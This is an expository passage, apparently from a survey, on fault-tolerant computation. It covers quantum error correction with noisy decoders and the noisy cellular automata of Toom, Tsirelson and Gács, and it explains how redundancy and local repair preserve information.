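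Fawzi and colleagues therefore ask how long a circuit can preserve an unknown quantum state, which a classical memory can't hold. In their proof, they consider two copies of the circuit running side by side and track the entanglement between them, a kind of correlation that classical messages can't create. Under noise such as depolarizing, each qubit has some probability p of losing all its entanglement in a given step. If each copy has m qubits, all 2m lose their entanglement at once with probability p²ᵐ, and nothing in the classical records can then restore it. The entanglement therefore shrinks, on a suitable measure, by at least the fraction p²ᵐ at each step, so no circuit can preserve an unknown qubit for longer than a time exponential in m. A different argument gives a limit of the same form for noise such as amplitude damping, which confirms Ben-Or and colleagues' conjecture about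 their refrigerator.

The result also sets a minimum size. A fault-tolerant computation of T steps on n logical qubits, the encoded qubits that hold the data, needs at least

max{n/Q, α log T}

physical qubits. Q is the quantum capacity of the noise, the highest rate at which qubits exposed to it can carry quantum information reliably. If Q is one half, every logical qubit costs at least two physical ones. The constant α depends only on the noise.

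The second term grows with the logarithm of the task's length, as in the bound by Bharti and colleagues. For noise that randomises each qubit with a probability of 1% per step, it requires only three physical qubits for a trillion steps, but real codes need many more. If the probability is above one third, Q is zero and fault tolerance is impossible in this model, even with a perfect controller. Reliable classical control therefore cannot replace redundancy in the qubits.

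### Moving the decoder onto the qubits

Fault tolerance doesn't strictly need a perfect controller either. Aharonov and Ben-Or's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Error Rate*, which presents work first published in 1997, proves that a threshold exists for machines built entirely from noisy quantum gates, with no measurements or classical operations until the computation ends. The machines still need fresh qubits throughout.

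Quantum gates can carry out any classical calculation, so a circuit of qubits can work out the error from the syndrome. If it did so only once for each block, a single fault could spoil the whole list of corrections. Aharonov and Ben-Or instead compute the syndrome m times for a block of m qubits and use each result to correct a different qubit. No single calculation has to be especially reliable, because a fault in it damages at most one data qubit, which a later cycle can repair. As in von Neumann's bundles, no single part decides for all the others.

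The same precaution applies to the ancillas. Before the machine uses a group of them to measure a syndrome, it has to check that they are in the right joint state. A single check bit would be another weak point, so Aharonov and Ben-Or prepare a separate one for every qubit in the block. One fault in the checking circuit can still reach four qubits of a block, so their construction needs a code that repairs at least four errors, whereas Steane's repairs only one.

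The number of qubits and the running time both grow by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Aharonov and Ben-Or also estimate a threshold of about one fault in a million operations, but that figure is for a version of their scheme with error-free measurements and classical operations. It doesn't show what fault rate a machine could tolerate if those operations could also fail.

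Gottesman's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Local Gates* (1999) likewise treats measurement and fast classical computation as useful but unnecessary. A quantum circuit can replace the classical computer if its design follows the principles of a fault-tolerant classical computer. When gates can connect only nearby qubits, the designer can set aside regions among the data qubits for these calculations. Gottesman adds that a reliable classical computer makes the task considerably simpler.

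Veroni, Paler and Giudice (2024), in *Universal quantum computation via scalable measurement-free error correction*, give a more recent estimate of the error rate that a quantum computer can tolerate when it corrects errors without measurements. They start with a code that stores one logical qubit in nine physical ones, then repeatedly encode each physical qubit in the same way, giving blocks of 81 and then 729. In simulations with random errors after every gate, they find a threshold of about 0.12%, comparable to that of similar designs with measurements.

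The main loss is in decoding quality. A code's distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one valid state into another, and a code of distance d can in principle repair any (d−1)/2 errors. The 729-qubit code has distance 27, so an ideal decoder could repair any 13 errors. In the measurement-free version, each small block has to repair itself separately because complex decoding is hard to build from noisy gates. This version therefore guarantees the repair of only seven errors, as if the distance were 15.

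Veroni and colleagues illustrate the difference with nine copies of a bit in three groups of three. Suppose four copies are wrong, two in one group and two in another. A vote among all nine gives the right answer by five to four. But if each group votes first and then the three groups vote, the wrong answer wins by two to one.

In return, the machine doesn't have to wait for measurements or a decoder. Measuring neutral atoms is slow, and Veroni and colleagues estimate that the measurement-free design could run faster on neutral-atom hardware for effective distances up to about 15. The ion-trap experiment in *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* ran a search algorithm on three logical qubits, encoded in eight physical ones, without measuring anything along the way. Its codes could detect errors but not correct them, so it didn't test whether such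 a machine can keep correcting errors over many cycles.

Known schemes that do without the classical computer also need many more qubits for large computations. Gottesman's 2013 scheme keeps the ratio of physical to logical qubits constant as the computation grows, but only if classical computation is fast and reliable. He describes this as outsourcing part of the redundancy to classical bits, which his ratio doesn't count. Without fast and reliable classical computation, a threshold still exists, but the known ratios grow with the computation. Nobody knew at the time whether classical computers built from noisy parts could achieve a constant ratio.

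Gottesman also points out that the assumption is absurdly strong if taken literally. If classical computation took no time, an ordinary computer could simulate the whole quantum computation instantly, and nobody would need the qubits. He rules out such shortcuts by stipulation and allows very long classical calculations only for decoding.

### A memory with a faulty decoder

Theorists studied faulty decoders in classical memories long before quantum error correction existed. Vasić and colleagues describe a result by Taylor and Kuznetsov for memories in which each stored bit flips with a fixed probability per cycle. Every gate in the correction circuit can also fail, so the syndromes, the decoding and the recovery are all unreliable. If both fault rates are low enough, a sufficiently large memory can preserve its data for as long as desired.

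The proof relies on low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few bits and each bit takes part in only a few checks, however large the memory is. Deciding whether to flip a bit therefore takes a fixed number of gates, so the chance of a wrong decision doesn't grow with the memory. The stored string is almost never exactly right, but the faulty circuit keeps the number of errors low enough for a perfect decoder to recover the data at the end. The scheme still has a trusted decoder, but uses it only once, at the final reading.

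Vasić and colleagues, like Preskill, trust ordinary chips and see no need for such precautions in a quantum computer's decoder. According to *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes*, today's qubits typically fail between once in a thousand and once in a hundred operations or cycles. Replacing the chip with a circuit of qubits would therefore swap the machine's most reliable component for its least reliable ones. Engineers have good reason to keep the chip for the foreseeable future, and its speed is a more pressing concern than its faults.

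### Keeping up with the qubits

Preskill assumed that the classical computer would be as fast as necessary. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) distinguishes two speed requirements, in addition to accuracy. The decoder must process syndromes at least as fast as the hardware produces them, and it must deliver each result before any operation that depends on it.

Many operations can go ahead without the decoder's result. A Clifford gate turns one simple error into another, so the computer can update its record of pending corrections and adjust the answer later. Most useful algorithms also need gates that don't allow this. The T gate, for example, turns a bit flip into a combination of two different errors, which the record can't represent, so the quantum computer has to wait for the decoder and make any correction before it continues.

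If the decoder is even slightly too slow, these waits grow exponentially. Suppose decoding a batch of syndromes takes 10% longer than the hardware took to produce it. The qubits still need checking while the machine waits, so by the time the decoder finishes, a new batch 10% larger than the last has built up. After 100 waits, the delay is about 14,000 times as long as it was at the start.

Delay also exposes the qubits to more noise. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Real-Time Quantum Error Correction* (2025) simulates this by adding random errors in proportion to the computation a decoder needs. Of the two neural-network decoders compared, the one that needed less computation performed substantially better with these added errors. A slow controller can therefore cause errors in the data even if every correction it orders is right.

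The time available depends on the hardware. Superconducting qubits produce a new syndrome about every microsecond, but trapped ions and neutral atoms take up to a few milliseconds. Yang and colleagues built a decoder for a superconducting processor and used it on a distance-3 surface code with 17 qubits. A surface code arranges qubits on a flat grid so that each check involves only neighbours.

The decoder, a small neural network on a reprogrammable chip, took 124 nanoseconds per result. The whole loop, from the end of a measurement to the start of the correcting pulse, took 550 nanoseconds, well within the cycle of 1.25 microseconds. Decoding took less than a quarter of that loop, while sampling the measurement signal took 222 nanoseconds and other electronic delays took 180. The encoded qubit was still far from reliable, failing in about 7% of cycles. That rate hardly changed when a slower,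 standard decoder analysed the same kind of data afterwards, which shows that decoding in real time need not reduce accuracy.

Larger codes will make the timing harder to meet. Yang and colleagues estimate that the best current chips of this type could run their decoder up to a distance of about 13. Collecting results from more qubits also takes more connections, and communication can easily take longer than the calculation. In *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026), the link to the decoder alone took 34 microseconds, or more than 30 cycles of a typical superconducting machine, although better links could reduce this to less than a microsecond.

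Neutral atoms leave more time for decoding. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) reports a delay of 0.76 milliseconds between the end of the camera exposure that reads the atoms and the decoded result, for a distance-7 code. The test used a real atom array's control hardware but simulated syndromes, so it measured the system's speed, not how well it corrected real errors.

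### Spreading the decoder over the machine

Even a very fast central computer would eventually be limited by the wiring that brings it data. Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake (2026), in *Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes*, consider a square patch of surface code L qubits wide. The patch produces about L² bits of syndrome per cycle, but wires of fixed capacity and density can carry only about L bits per cycle across its edge, so doubling the width quadruples the data but only doubles the capacity. Paletta (2026), in *Local decoder for the toric code via signal exchange*, lists dependence on central processors among the main obstacles to building machines large enough for fault tolerance.

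Selub and colleagues instead put a tiny classical processor at every site of the grid and let each one communicate only with its neighbours. In the surface code, the failed checks mark the ends of chains of errors. The processors exchange signals and apply corrections that move these marks down and to the left. The marks in each cluster of errors drift towards the same corner until they meet and cancel out. No processor needs information about the cluster's size or boundaries. In simulations with bit flips and faulty checks, the method has a threshold of about 1.1%, and it keeps working while the machine computes.

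Each processor needs only a fixed number of bits, however large the machine is, but Selub and colleagues assume that those bits are free of noise and that all the processors run in sync. The design also keeps a separate noiseless computer to hold the program and receive the final results. That computer does no decoding, so it can't develop a backlog, but it must still give the right instructions.

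Lake's *Local active error correction from simulated confinement* (2025) had earlier removed the need for exact timing, because a perfectly reliable shared clock is itself a form of central control. That design needed more bits per site as the machine grew, and those bits also had to be noiseless. Lake would have preferred a design that tolerated errors in them, and left open whether a decoder could overcome these limits without the intricate methods that Gács developed for classical automata. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) describes a local decoder that needs no reliable classical computer.

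## How does Toom's rule preserve information when every cell can fail?

The local decoders for quantum codes still need some noiseless bits, a reliable program or both. An ordinary bit can survive with much less. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, and at each step every cell updates its state based on its own state and those of a few neighbours. In a noisy automaton, each cell also has some chance of ending up in the wrong state at every step. There is no voter or controller outside the grid, so cells that can themselves fail have to do all the repairs.

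Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, calls an automaton noisy if a cell can enter any state with positive probability, whatever states its neighbours are in. Such an automaton should at least be able to preserve a single bit. If every cell starts at 0, or every cell starts at 1, the automaton preserves the bit when the probability that any given cell holds the opposite value stays below, say, one third at every later time. An automaton is ergodic if it reaches the same long-run statistics from every starting state, so an ergodic automaton loses the bit.

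Every finite noisy automaton is ergodic, meaning that it eventually loses all information about its initial state. This happens because all its cells will eventually fail in the same step, as will all the parts of a quantum memory of fixed size. Only an infinite grid can therefore preserve a bit forever. On a finite grid, the question is how quickly the bit's lifetime grows with grid size.

### Why ordinary majority voting fails

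On a line, the obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This corrects a single wrong cell in one step. But two or more adjacent wrong cells stay wrong, because each has at least one wrong neighbour, which gives the wrong value a majority.

Noise moves the ends of the island. A fault just outside an end makes the island one cell longer, a fault in the last cell makes it one cell shorter, and the rule undoes neither change. If both faults are equally likely, an island of ten cells has about a 1% chance of growing to 1,000 cells before it vanishes, and the average time it takes to vanish is infinite. Noise also keeps creating new islands. Lawrence Gray proved in 1987 that this rule and a class of similar rules on a line all lose the bit. One-dimensional automata that preserve a bit need far more complicated cells.

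On a two-dimensional grid, each cell can take the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours. Without noise, a 3 × 3 square of wrong cells then stays unchanged, because even a corner cell agrees with two of its neighbours. Noise helps a little by wearing away the corners. In simulations with unbiased noise, which pushes cells towards 0 and 1 equally often, an island of wrong cells n cells wide disappears in roughly n² steps. Simulations also suggest that five-cell voting preserves a bit under such noise, but nobody has proved it.

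Biased noise is a much more serious problem. *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) compares the force that shrinks an island to surface pressure, which depends on how sharply the surface curves. The edge of a large island is nearly straight, so the island shrinks at a speed of about 1/n. Noise that favours the island's value pushes the edge outwards at a speed that doesn't depend on n. Islands above a certain size therefore grow, however slight the bias, and such islands are bound to appear on an infinite grid. Real components rarely fail equally often in both directions, so a memory that depends on balanced noise isn't much use.

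### The shrinking triangle

Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and only two neighbours, the ones to its north and east. Three Russian mathematicians first simulated the rule in 1969, and the method that Andrei Toom published in 1974 can prove that it works. The diagram shows what happens, without noise, to a triangular island of ten 1s surrounded by 0s, with north at the top.

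```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
1 . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
1 1 . .    1 . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
1 1 1 .    1 1 . .    1 . . .    . . . .    . . . .
1 1 1 1    1 1 1 .    1 1 . .    1 . . .    . . . .
```

Each cell on the diagonal side has a 0 to its north and a 0 to its east, so it changes to 0. The other cells in the triangle have 1s in both places and don't change. A 0 just to the left of the triangle has a 1 to its east, but it stays 0 because the cell to its north is also 0. The 0s just below the triangle stay 0 for the same reason, with north and east exchanged. The left and bottom sides therefore stay still while the diagonal moves in by one cell per step. In general, according to *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (Ponselet, 2013), a triangle with its left side at x = a, its bottom at y = b and its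 diagonal at x + y = c is gone after c − a − b + 1 steps. Here a and b are 0 and c is 3, which gives four steps.

Every finite island fits inside some triangle of this kind. Toom's rule is also monotone, meaning that changing some cells from 0 to 1 can never make a cell become 0 when it would otherwise have become 1. The island may therefore fill in some gaps at first, but it can't spread beyond the triangle and must vanish by the time a full triangle would. The 3 × 3 square that five-cell voting leaves unchanged disappears in five steps under Toom's rule.

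Lake and Ro (2025) explain in *Squeezing codes* that any such rule must begin the repair before there has been time to establish which side of a boundary is the inside of the island. Toom's rule doesn't need this information, because every finite island has a side that faces northeast, and the rule moves that side inwards whether the island consists of 1s or 0s.

The rule also withstands biased noise. Faults that only produce 1s slow the retreat of the diagonal and push the other two sides outwards. But if they are rare enough, the triangle still shrinks at a speed that doesn't depend on its size. Gács shows a simulation in which 4% of updates fail, always in favour of the island, and the island still disappears.

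### Which rules erase every island?

Toom called an automaton an eroder if, without noise, it removes every finite island of wrong cells. He found a geometric test for monotone rules with two states. Suppose the right value is 0. A null set is a group of cells in the neighbourhood that force a cell to become 0 whenever they are all 0. The convex hull of a null set is the shape that a rubber band stretched around its cells would enclose. The rule is an eroder if and only if no single point lies in the convex hull of every null set.

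| Rule | Smallest null sets | Point common to all the hulls |
|---|---|---|
| Three-cell vote on a line | Any two of the three cells | The central cell |
| Five-cell vote in the plane | Any three of the five cells | The central cell |
| Toom's rule | Any two of the three cells | None |

With the cell itself at (0,0), its northern neighbour at (0,1) and its eastern neighbour at (1,0), the null sets of Toom's rule are {(0,0), (0,1)}, {(0,0), (1,0)} and {(0,1), (1,0)}. Their hulls are the three sides of a triangle. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three, so the rule is an eroder. (Gács's survey misprints the third pair as {(1,0), (1,1)}; Ponselet has it right.)

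The common point can lie between cells. Gács gives a rule under which a cell becomes 1 if at least one of (0,0) and (1,1) is 1 and at least one of (0,1) and (1,0) is 1. Its smallest null sets are the two pairs of opposite corners of a square. The diagonals joining them cross at (½, ½), so the rule is not an eroder.

Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2026), in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours*, explain erosion through the speeds at which straight edges move. Under Toom's rule, two sides of the triangle stay still and the third moves inward at speed 1, so the total speed is 1. A positive total means that the triangle shrinks around whatever is inside it, even if some sides don't move. A monotone rule is an eroder exactly when some set of edges encloses a finite shape and has a positive total speed, after weighting each edge by its direction.

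To preserve a bit against noise of either kind, a rule has to erode islands of both values. Toom's rule does, because a majority vote treats 0 and 1 alike. On a line, no monotone two-state rule can erode both. Ponselet's proof starts from the fact that all hulls on a line are intervals. If the rule erodes islands of 1s, two of its null sets must have intervals that don't overlap. Any group of cells that can force a 1 must include a cell from each of these null sets, since otherwise the rule would have to output 0 and 1 at once. The hull of every such group therefore covers the gap between the two intervals. Because these hulls share a point, islands of 0s can survive.

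Toom's rule also requires all cells to use the same north and east. The corner could point northwest, southwest or southeast instead, and each of these versions is also an eroder. But Swart and colleagues conjecture that if each cell uses one of the four versions, chosen at random with equal probability at each step, the automaton loses its memory because no edge has a preferred direction to move. In the terms used earlier, the shared orientation is a fixed reference, although Swart and colleagues don't make this comparison.

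### From shrinking islands to a guarantee

New faults keep arriving while old islands shrink, and islands can merge, so a shrinking triangle alone doesn't prove that the bit is safe. Toom's stability theorem of 1980 shows that every monotone two-state eroder is stable under these conditions. This means that if all cells start at 0, the probability that a given cell is wrong stays below a bound h(ε) at all times, and h(ε) goes to zero as the noise level ε does. For Toom's rule, the same holds if all cells start at 1, so the grid preserves the bit. If a monotone rule is not an eroder, any amount of noise in the unfavourable direction eventually destroys the information.

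The theorem's only assumption about the noise is that, for every finite set S of places and times, the probability of faults at all of them is at most ε^|S|, where |S| is the size of S. Independent faults at rate ε satisfy this, but the faults may also be biased, vary from place to place or be somewhat correlated.

The condition rules out common causes of failure, which are as dangerous here as a bad batch of ancillas is to a quantum code. If ε is 1%, the probability that five given cells fail together must be at most one in ten billion, so a power failure that hit the whole grid once in a billion steps would violate the condition.

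The proof is a version of what physicists call a contour argument. Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, simplifies it as follows.

1. Suppose that a cell is wrong at some moment. Either a fault has just occurred there, or at least two of the three cells that went into the vote were wrong one step earlier. The same is true of those cells, and so on back in time. Since every cell was right at the start, each line of descent must end in a fault.
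2. This history can contain many more wrong cells than faults. Gács extracts from it a tree, called an explanation tree, that connects the wrong cell to n of the faults with at most 4(n − 1) links. This is where the shrinking triangle comes in. Going back in time, the triangle around the cells responsible gets wider by one unit per step. A single fault is a point and has no width, so a wide triangle needs many separate faults. An error can therefore persist for a long time only if many faults contributed to it.
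3. The number of possible trees with n faults is at most Cⁿ for some constant C, and by the theorem's condition each of them occurs with a probability of at most εⁿ. The chance that the cell is wrong is therefore at most Cε + (Cε)² + (Cε)³ + …, which is small if ε is well below 1/C.

The sum doesn't depend on how long the automaton has been running, so the guarantee lasts forever. For the three-dimensional computer described below, Gács calculates that a given cell is wrong with probability at most 96ε if the grid is infinite and ε is less than about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

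Reading the bit still requires something outside the grid. Any single cell is sometimes wrong, so a reader would want to compare many of them. Ponselet and Augustin de Maere help justify this by proving that, at low noise, the correlation between the states of two cells falls exponentially with the distance between them.

### How much noise can Toom's rule withstand?

According to Gács, simulations suggest that Toom's rule works up to a fault rate of about 6%. The limit depends on how strongly the noise favours one value. Ponselet reports a limit of about 9% for unbiased noise. In *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025) estimate 5.3% for noise that always pushes cells towards the same value.

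The limits that mathematicians can prove are much lower. Swart and colleagues followed Toom's method carefully and got a limit of 3⁻²¹, or about one fault in ten billion updates. They raised this to one in 12,000 with a better way of adding up the contours, but that is still more than 600 times below their own simulated value. The gap is mostly due to the method of proof. A contour argument adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which faults could explain an error, even though many of them overlap, so it greatly overestimates the probability of an error.

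All these figures are for transient (temporary) faults. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (2007) cites a proof by McCann that Toom's rule fails if some cells are also permanently faulty, however few. The same is true of every monotone two-state rule on a two-dimensional grid. A simple, related three-dimensional rule tolerates both kinds of fault.

### Other ways to erase an island

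For decades, Toom's rule was almost the only simple automaton known to preserve a bit under biased noise. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) proves that majority votes over other neighbourhoods also work if the neighbourhoods are lopsided enough, and uses machine learning to find many further candidates. Votes over a neighbourhood that looks the same after a half-turn don't work. They fail Toom's test because the convex hull of every majority contains the neighbourhood's centre.

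Lake and Ro's squeezing codes work without majority votes. In the simplest of them, called R, a cell stays 1 at even steps only if its northern and southern neighbours are also 1. At odd steps, it becomes 1 if it or its eastern or western neighbour is 1. An island of 1s five cells wide and six tall is therefore seven wide and four tall after two steps, nine wide and two tall after four, and gone after five. An island of 0s gets taller and narrower until it disappears. Unlike a triangle under Toom's rule, an island can gain cells before it disappears. For example, an island of 1s that is 10 cells wide and 20 tall would grow from 200 cells to 216 in two steps.

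Toom's test shows that the two steps together form an eroder. If the odd step comes first, a cell ends up as 0 whenever all three cells in any one of three rows are 0, whether that is the row above, its own row or the row below. The hulls of these null sets are three parallel lines, which never meet. A similar check works for islands of 0s, so the stability theorem applies. In Lake and Ro's simulations, the limit for R was a noise strength of about 15%. This isn't directly comparable with the figures for Toom's rule, because their noise replaces a cell's value with a random one, which is sometimes correct.

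When cells update at random times rather than together, the limit for R drops to about 3%, and another of the four squeezing codes that Lake and Ro study stops working. In *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, Chakraborty and Lee (2026) proved that R still works without a common clock if noise is sufficiently low, even when one of its two kinds of update happens somewhat more often than the other. Gray had proved in 1999 that Toom's rule also works without a common clock at sufficiently low noise.

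### A computer made of Toom's rule

A grid that holds a single bit doesn't compute anything. Gács and Reif turned Toom's rule into a computer by adding a third dimension. They start with any one-dimensional cellular automaton, such as one that can run any program, and replace each of its cells with a flat sheet of cells. At the start, all the cells in a sheet hold the same symbol. Each step then has two parts:

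1. Within its own sheet, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours.
2. Each cell then applies the rule of the original automaton to its result and the results at the same position in the two adjacent sheets.

The second part carries out the computation. It can spread an error from one cell to the cells at the same position in neighbouring sheets, but never sideways within a sheet. A single triangle, repeated in every sheet, can therefore enclose all the errors that grow from one island, and it still shrinks by one unit per step. Toom's theorem already covered the version with infinite sheets, though Gács and Reif suspected that Toom hadn't noticed this consequence.

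Infinite sheets would need infinitely many copies of each symbol, so a real machine would have finite ones. Gács and Reif join the opposite edges of each sheet so that every cell has a northern and an eastern neighbour, making the sheet a torus, the surface of a ring. A band of wrong cells that goes all the way round has no northeastern corner, so Toom's rule can't erase it. The sheets must therefore be wide enough to make such bands very unlikely.

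If the original automaton has S cells and runs for T steps, there are about S × T chances for something to go wrong. The risk of a band falls exponentially with the width of the sheet, so the width need only grow in proportion to log(ST), and the number of copies of each symbol in proportion to log²(ST). For a million cells and a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm of ST is about 60, which gives 3,600 copies of each symbol, times a constant. Running the machine a thousand times longer would raise the 3,600 to about 4,900. The original proof needed slightly more copies and a fault rate below 10⁻²⁸, a figure that Gács and Reif called ridiculously small. A note added before publication credits Piotr Berman with the log²(ST) result and a fault-rate limit of 10⁻⁷.

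The machine doesn't need several of the parts that earlier designs had to trust. Cells communicate only with close neighbours, so it needs none of the long wires that von Neumann's shuffled bundles required. The input is encoded by copying each symbol across a sheet of cells, and almost any cell in the sheet gives the right output. Repairs don't slow the computation, because the machine completes one step of the original computation in each of its own steps.

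The three-dimensional design needs all its cells to update together, and Cook, Gács and Winfree (2008) point out in *Self-stabilizing synchronization in 3 dimensions* that it simply assumes this synchronisation. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* repeats a further objection by Gács, that three-dimensional arrays of unlimited size aren't physically realistic because their power use and heat output grow with their volume, while both power and heat have to pass through their surface.

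## How do Tsirelson's and Gács's automata organise repair along a line?

Toom's rule works because every finite island in the plane has a side that faces northeast. An island on a line has only two ends, and mathematicians who studied noisy automata came to suspect that no rule could make up for this. Their positive rates conjecture, as Gács states it in his survey of Toom's work, is that all noisy one-dimensional cellular automata are ergodic. If it were true, no noisy line of cells could store a bit forever. The name comes from the condition that every possible change in a cell happens at a rate above zero.

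Two results made the conjecture plausible. Physicists knew that one-dimensional systems in thermal equilibrium have no phase transitions if only nearby parts interact, so these systems lack the separate stable states that a memory needs. Gray (1982) proved the conjecture in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems on Z* for a class of two-state systems in which cells update at random times and respond only to their nearest neighbours. The neighbours must either always push a cell towards agreeing with them or always push it towards disagreeing.

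The difficulty shows at the edges of an island:

```
island of 1s     . . . 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 . . .
island of 0s     . . . 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 . . .
```

Each line has one edge with 1s on its left and 0s on its right. In the upper line, this edge is the right end of the island of 1s, so a repair should move it left. In the lower line, it is the left end of the island of 0s, so a repair should move it right. But the cells near the edge have the same neighbours in both cases, so a local rule must treat them the same way. The same is true of the edge with 0s on its left. A rule that moves both ends of an island of 1s inwards will therefore move both ends of an island of 0s outwards.

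This argument doesn't apply to a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin published in 1978, because under that rule one kind of edge opens into a growing stretch of alternating 0s and 1s instead of staying sharp. Without noise, the rule erases every finite island of either value. But Gács reports that Kihong Park's 1996 thesis showed that it fails under strongly biased noise.

A cell at the edge of a large island therefore needs information from far away, but each cell can hold only a fixed amount. Gács argues in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001) that this information has to come from some larger organisation of the cells, presumably a hierarchical one.

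### Breaking islands into pieces

Boris Tsirelson designed such a hierarchy before Gács did. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code*, by Shankar Balasubramanian, Margarita Davydova and Ethan Lake, explains how it works. Its three basic operations are leaving a cell's bit unchanged, swapping the bits of two neighbouring cells, and setting the bits of three neighbouring cells to their majority value.

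Tsirelson's automaton doesn't shrink a large island from its edges. It breaks the island into pieces that are small enough for a vote among three cells to remove. Suppose that nine cells should all hold 0, but two in the middle block are wrong:

```
start                 000  011  000
vote in each block    000  111  000
move the bits         010  010  010
vote in each block    000  000  000
```

The first vote spreads the error to the whole middle block, because the wrong value has a majority there. The automaton then moves the bits so that each new block contains one bit from each old block. Each new block now has only one wrong bit, which the next vote corrects. Moving the bits takes five rounds of swaps between neighbours. The swaps do the same job as the shuffle in von Neumann's bundles, but they don't need long wires.

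The vote and the five rounds of swaps together act as a majority vote on a larger scale. If each block of three stands for one bit, all three blocks end up standing for the majority of the original three bits. Tsirelson defined larger versions of the other two operations in a similar way. To swap two blocks, the automaton takes a vote in each and then moves the blocks past each other. To keep a block, it takes a vote in it and then leaves it in place while other blocks move. Each larger operation takes six steps.

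He then replaced the basic operations in these routines with the larger ones, and repeated the substitution at each level. After n levels, even the instruction to keep a bit is a routine that runs on 3ⁿ cells for 6ⁿ steps and includes votes on many scales. With six levels, that is 729 cells and 46,656 steps. The automaton stores its bit by running this routine repeatedly. To read the bit, a perfect decoder takes votes in groups of three, then does the same with the results until one bit is left.

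Suppose that all L = 3ⁿ cells start at 1. If the noise is weak enough, the probability that the decoder returns 0 after T repetitions of the routine is at most

T·exp(−αL^β), where β = log₃2 ≈ 0.63.

The constant α is positive, and β comes from the hierarchy of votes. Spoiling each vote takes two wrong inputs, so defeating n levels takes about 2ⁿ, or L^β, errors at the bottom. If L grows from 27 to 729, the number of errors needed grows from 8 to 64, so the probability of failure falls extremely fast.

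Tsirelson proved the bound by following how the joint distribution of errors changes over time. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a shorter proof for a slightly modified version of the automaton. They treat the automaton as a three-bit code encoded repeatedly in itself, much as Preskill did with Steane's code.

This design doesn't refute the positive rates conjecture, because its cells don't all follow the same rule. Whether a cell waits or swaps with its left neighbour, for example, depends on its position in the line and the current step of the routine. In a line of 729 cells, each cell would need about 10 bits to record its position and 16 to record the step. Tsirelson's design assumes that noise never affects this schedule of actions, so the schedule serves as a fixed reference, like von Neumann's wiring diagram. If the schedule were stored in ordinary cells, a single fault could leave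 a cell swapping at the wrong times indefinitely.

### Cells made of cells

Gács's automaton stores its schedule in ordinary cells and repairs the schedule along with the data. Georgii Kurdyumov outlined an automaton of this type in 1978 but never supplied the details. Gács worked them out in 1986 and so refuted the conjecture for cells that update together. His 2001 paper refutes it for cells that update at different times.

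The line is divided into colonies of Q neighbouring cells. Each cell's state is a string of bits split into fields. One field holds the cell's address, its position in the colony from 0 to Q−1. Another holds its age, which counts the steps of the colony's work period from 0 to U−1. Other fields hold data, results of calculations and messages to neighbours.

Gács points out that if a colony remembered one bit by keeping Q copies and restoring them by a vote at the end of each work period, it would achieve little more than a vote among three neighbours. Eventually, enough faults will hit one colony to corrupt most of its copies. The neighbouring colonies probably still have the right value, but using it to correct a whole colony requires an organisation wider than one colony.

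Gács therefore makes each colony simulate a larger cell. These larger cells form a line and follow a similar rule. They group into colonies that simulate still larger cells, and so on without limit. A corrupted colony is then one faulty cell in the line of larger cells, where the same methods can repair it.

To show how a colony can survive a single fault, Gács describes a simplified version. The colony holds three copies of the larger cell's state, and its work period goes as follows:

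1. The colony takes a majority vote among its three copies, position by position.
2. It fetches the corresponding results from the colonies on its left and right.
3. It applies the larger cell's rule to the three strings and puts the answer in the first third of a holding area.
4. It repeats the whole procedure from the beginning for the second third, and then again for the last.
5. In the final step, all cells copy their part of the holding area into their main data field at once.

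A single fault can spoil at most one of the three answers, and the vote in the next work period corrects it. If a fault changes a cell's address or age, the cell can restore the correct value from its neighbours, whose addresses should differ from its own by one and whose ages should match its own.

The larger cell therefore goes wrong only if at least two faults occur in the same work period. There are about Q × U places and times where a fault could occur, so the probability of two faults is on the order of (QUε)², where ε is the fault rate of a small cell. This has the form cε², with c = (QU)². If Q × U is 10,000 and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the fault rate at the next three levels is about 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁴. As with Steane's code, there is a threshold, which is 10⁻⁸ in this example. If ε were above it, the larger cells would be less reliable than the small ones.

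Gács keeps cells a fixed size even though every cell belongs to a colony at every level of an unlimited hierarchy. He does this by spreading the state of each larger cell across the smaller cells of its colony. In one of his illustrations, a colony has 31 cells of 12 bits each. Five of a cell's bits give its address and one carries data. The data bits of the first 12 cells, read in order, give the 12-bit state of the larger cell, including its five-bit address in its own colony of 31 larger cells. If that address is 17, its five bits are stored in five different small cells, one bit in each.

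Corrections also have to pass down the hierarchy, because reliable larger cells would be no use if the small ones kept decaying. Each colony uses the state of its larger cell to correct its members. The bit that the automaton must remember is part of the state at every level, and each larger cell copies it to all the cells in its colony.

Gács's proof that the bit survives follows the same path. To check a cell at time t, he considers the colony that contains it, then the larger colony that contains that one, and so on up to a level so slow that its first work period has barely begun. At that level, the bit has almost certainly not changed since the start. The correct value then passes down to the small cell. This can fail at any level, but the failure probabilities shrink so quickly from one level to the next that they add up to less than one third. The small cell therefore holds the right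 bit with probability above two thirds, however large t is.

### When faults damage the organisation

The argument so far assumes that a corrupted colony will behave like a cell with a transient fault. But faults can also destroy the colony itself, leaving nothing to carry out the larger cell's rule. Gács distinguishes four types of damage.

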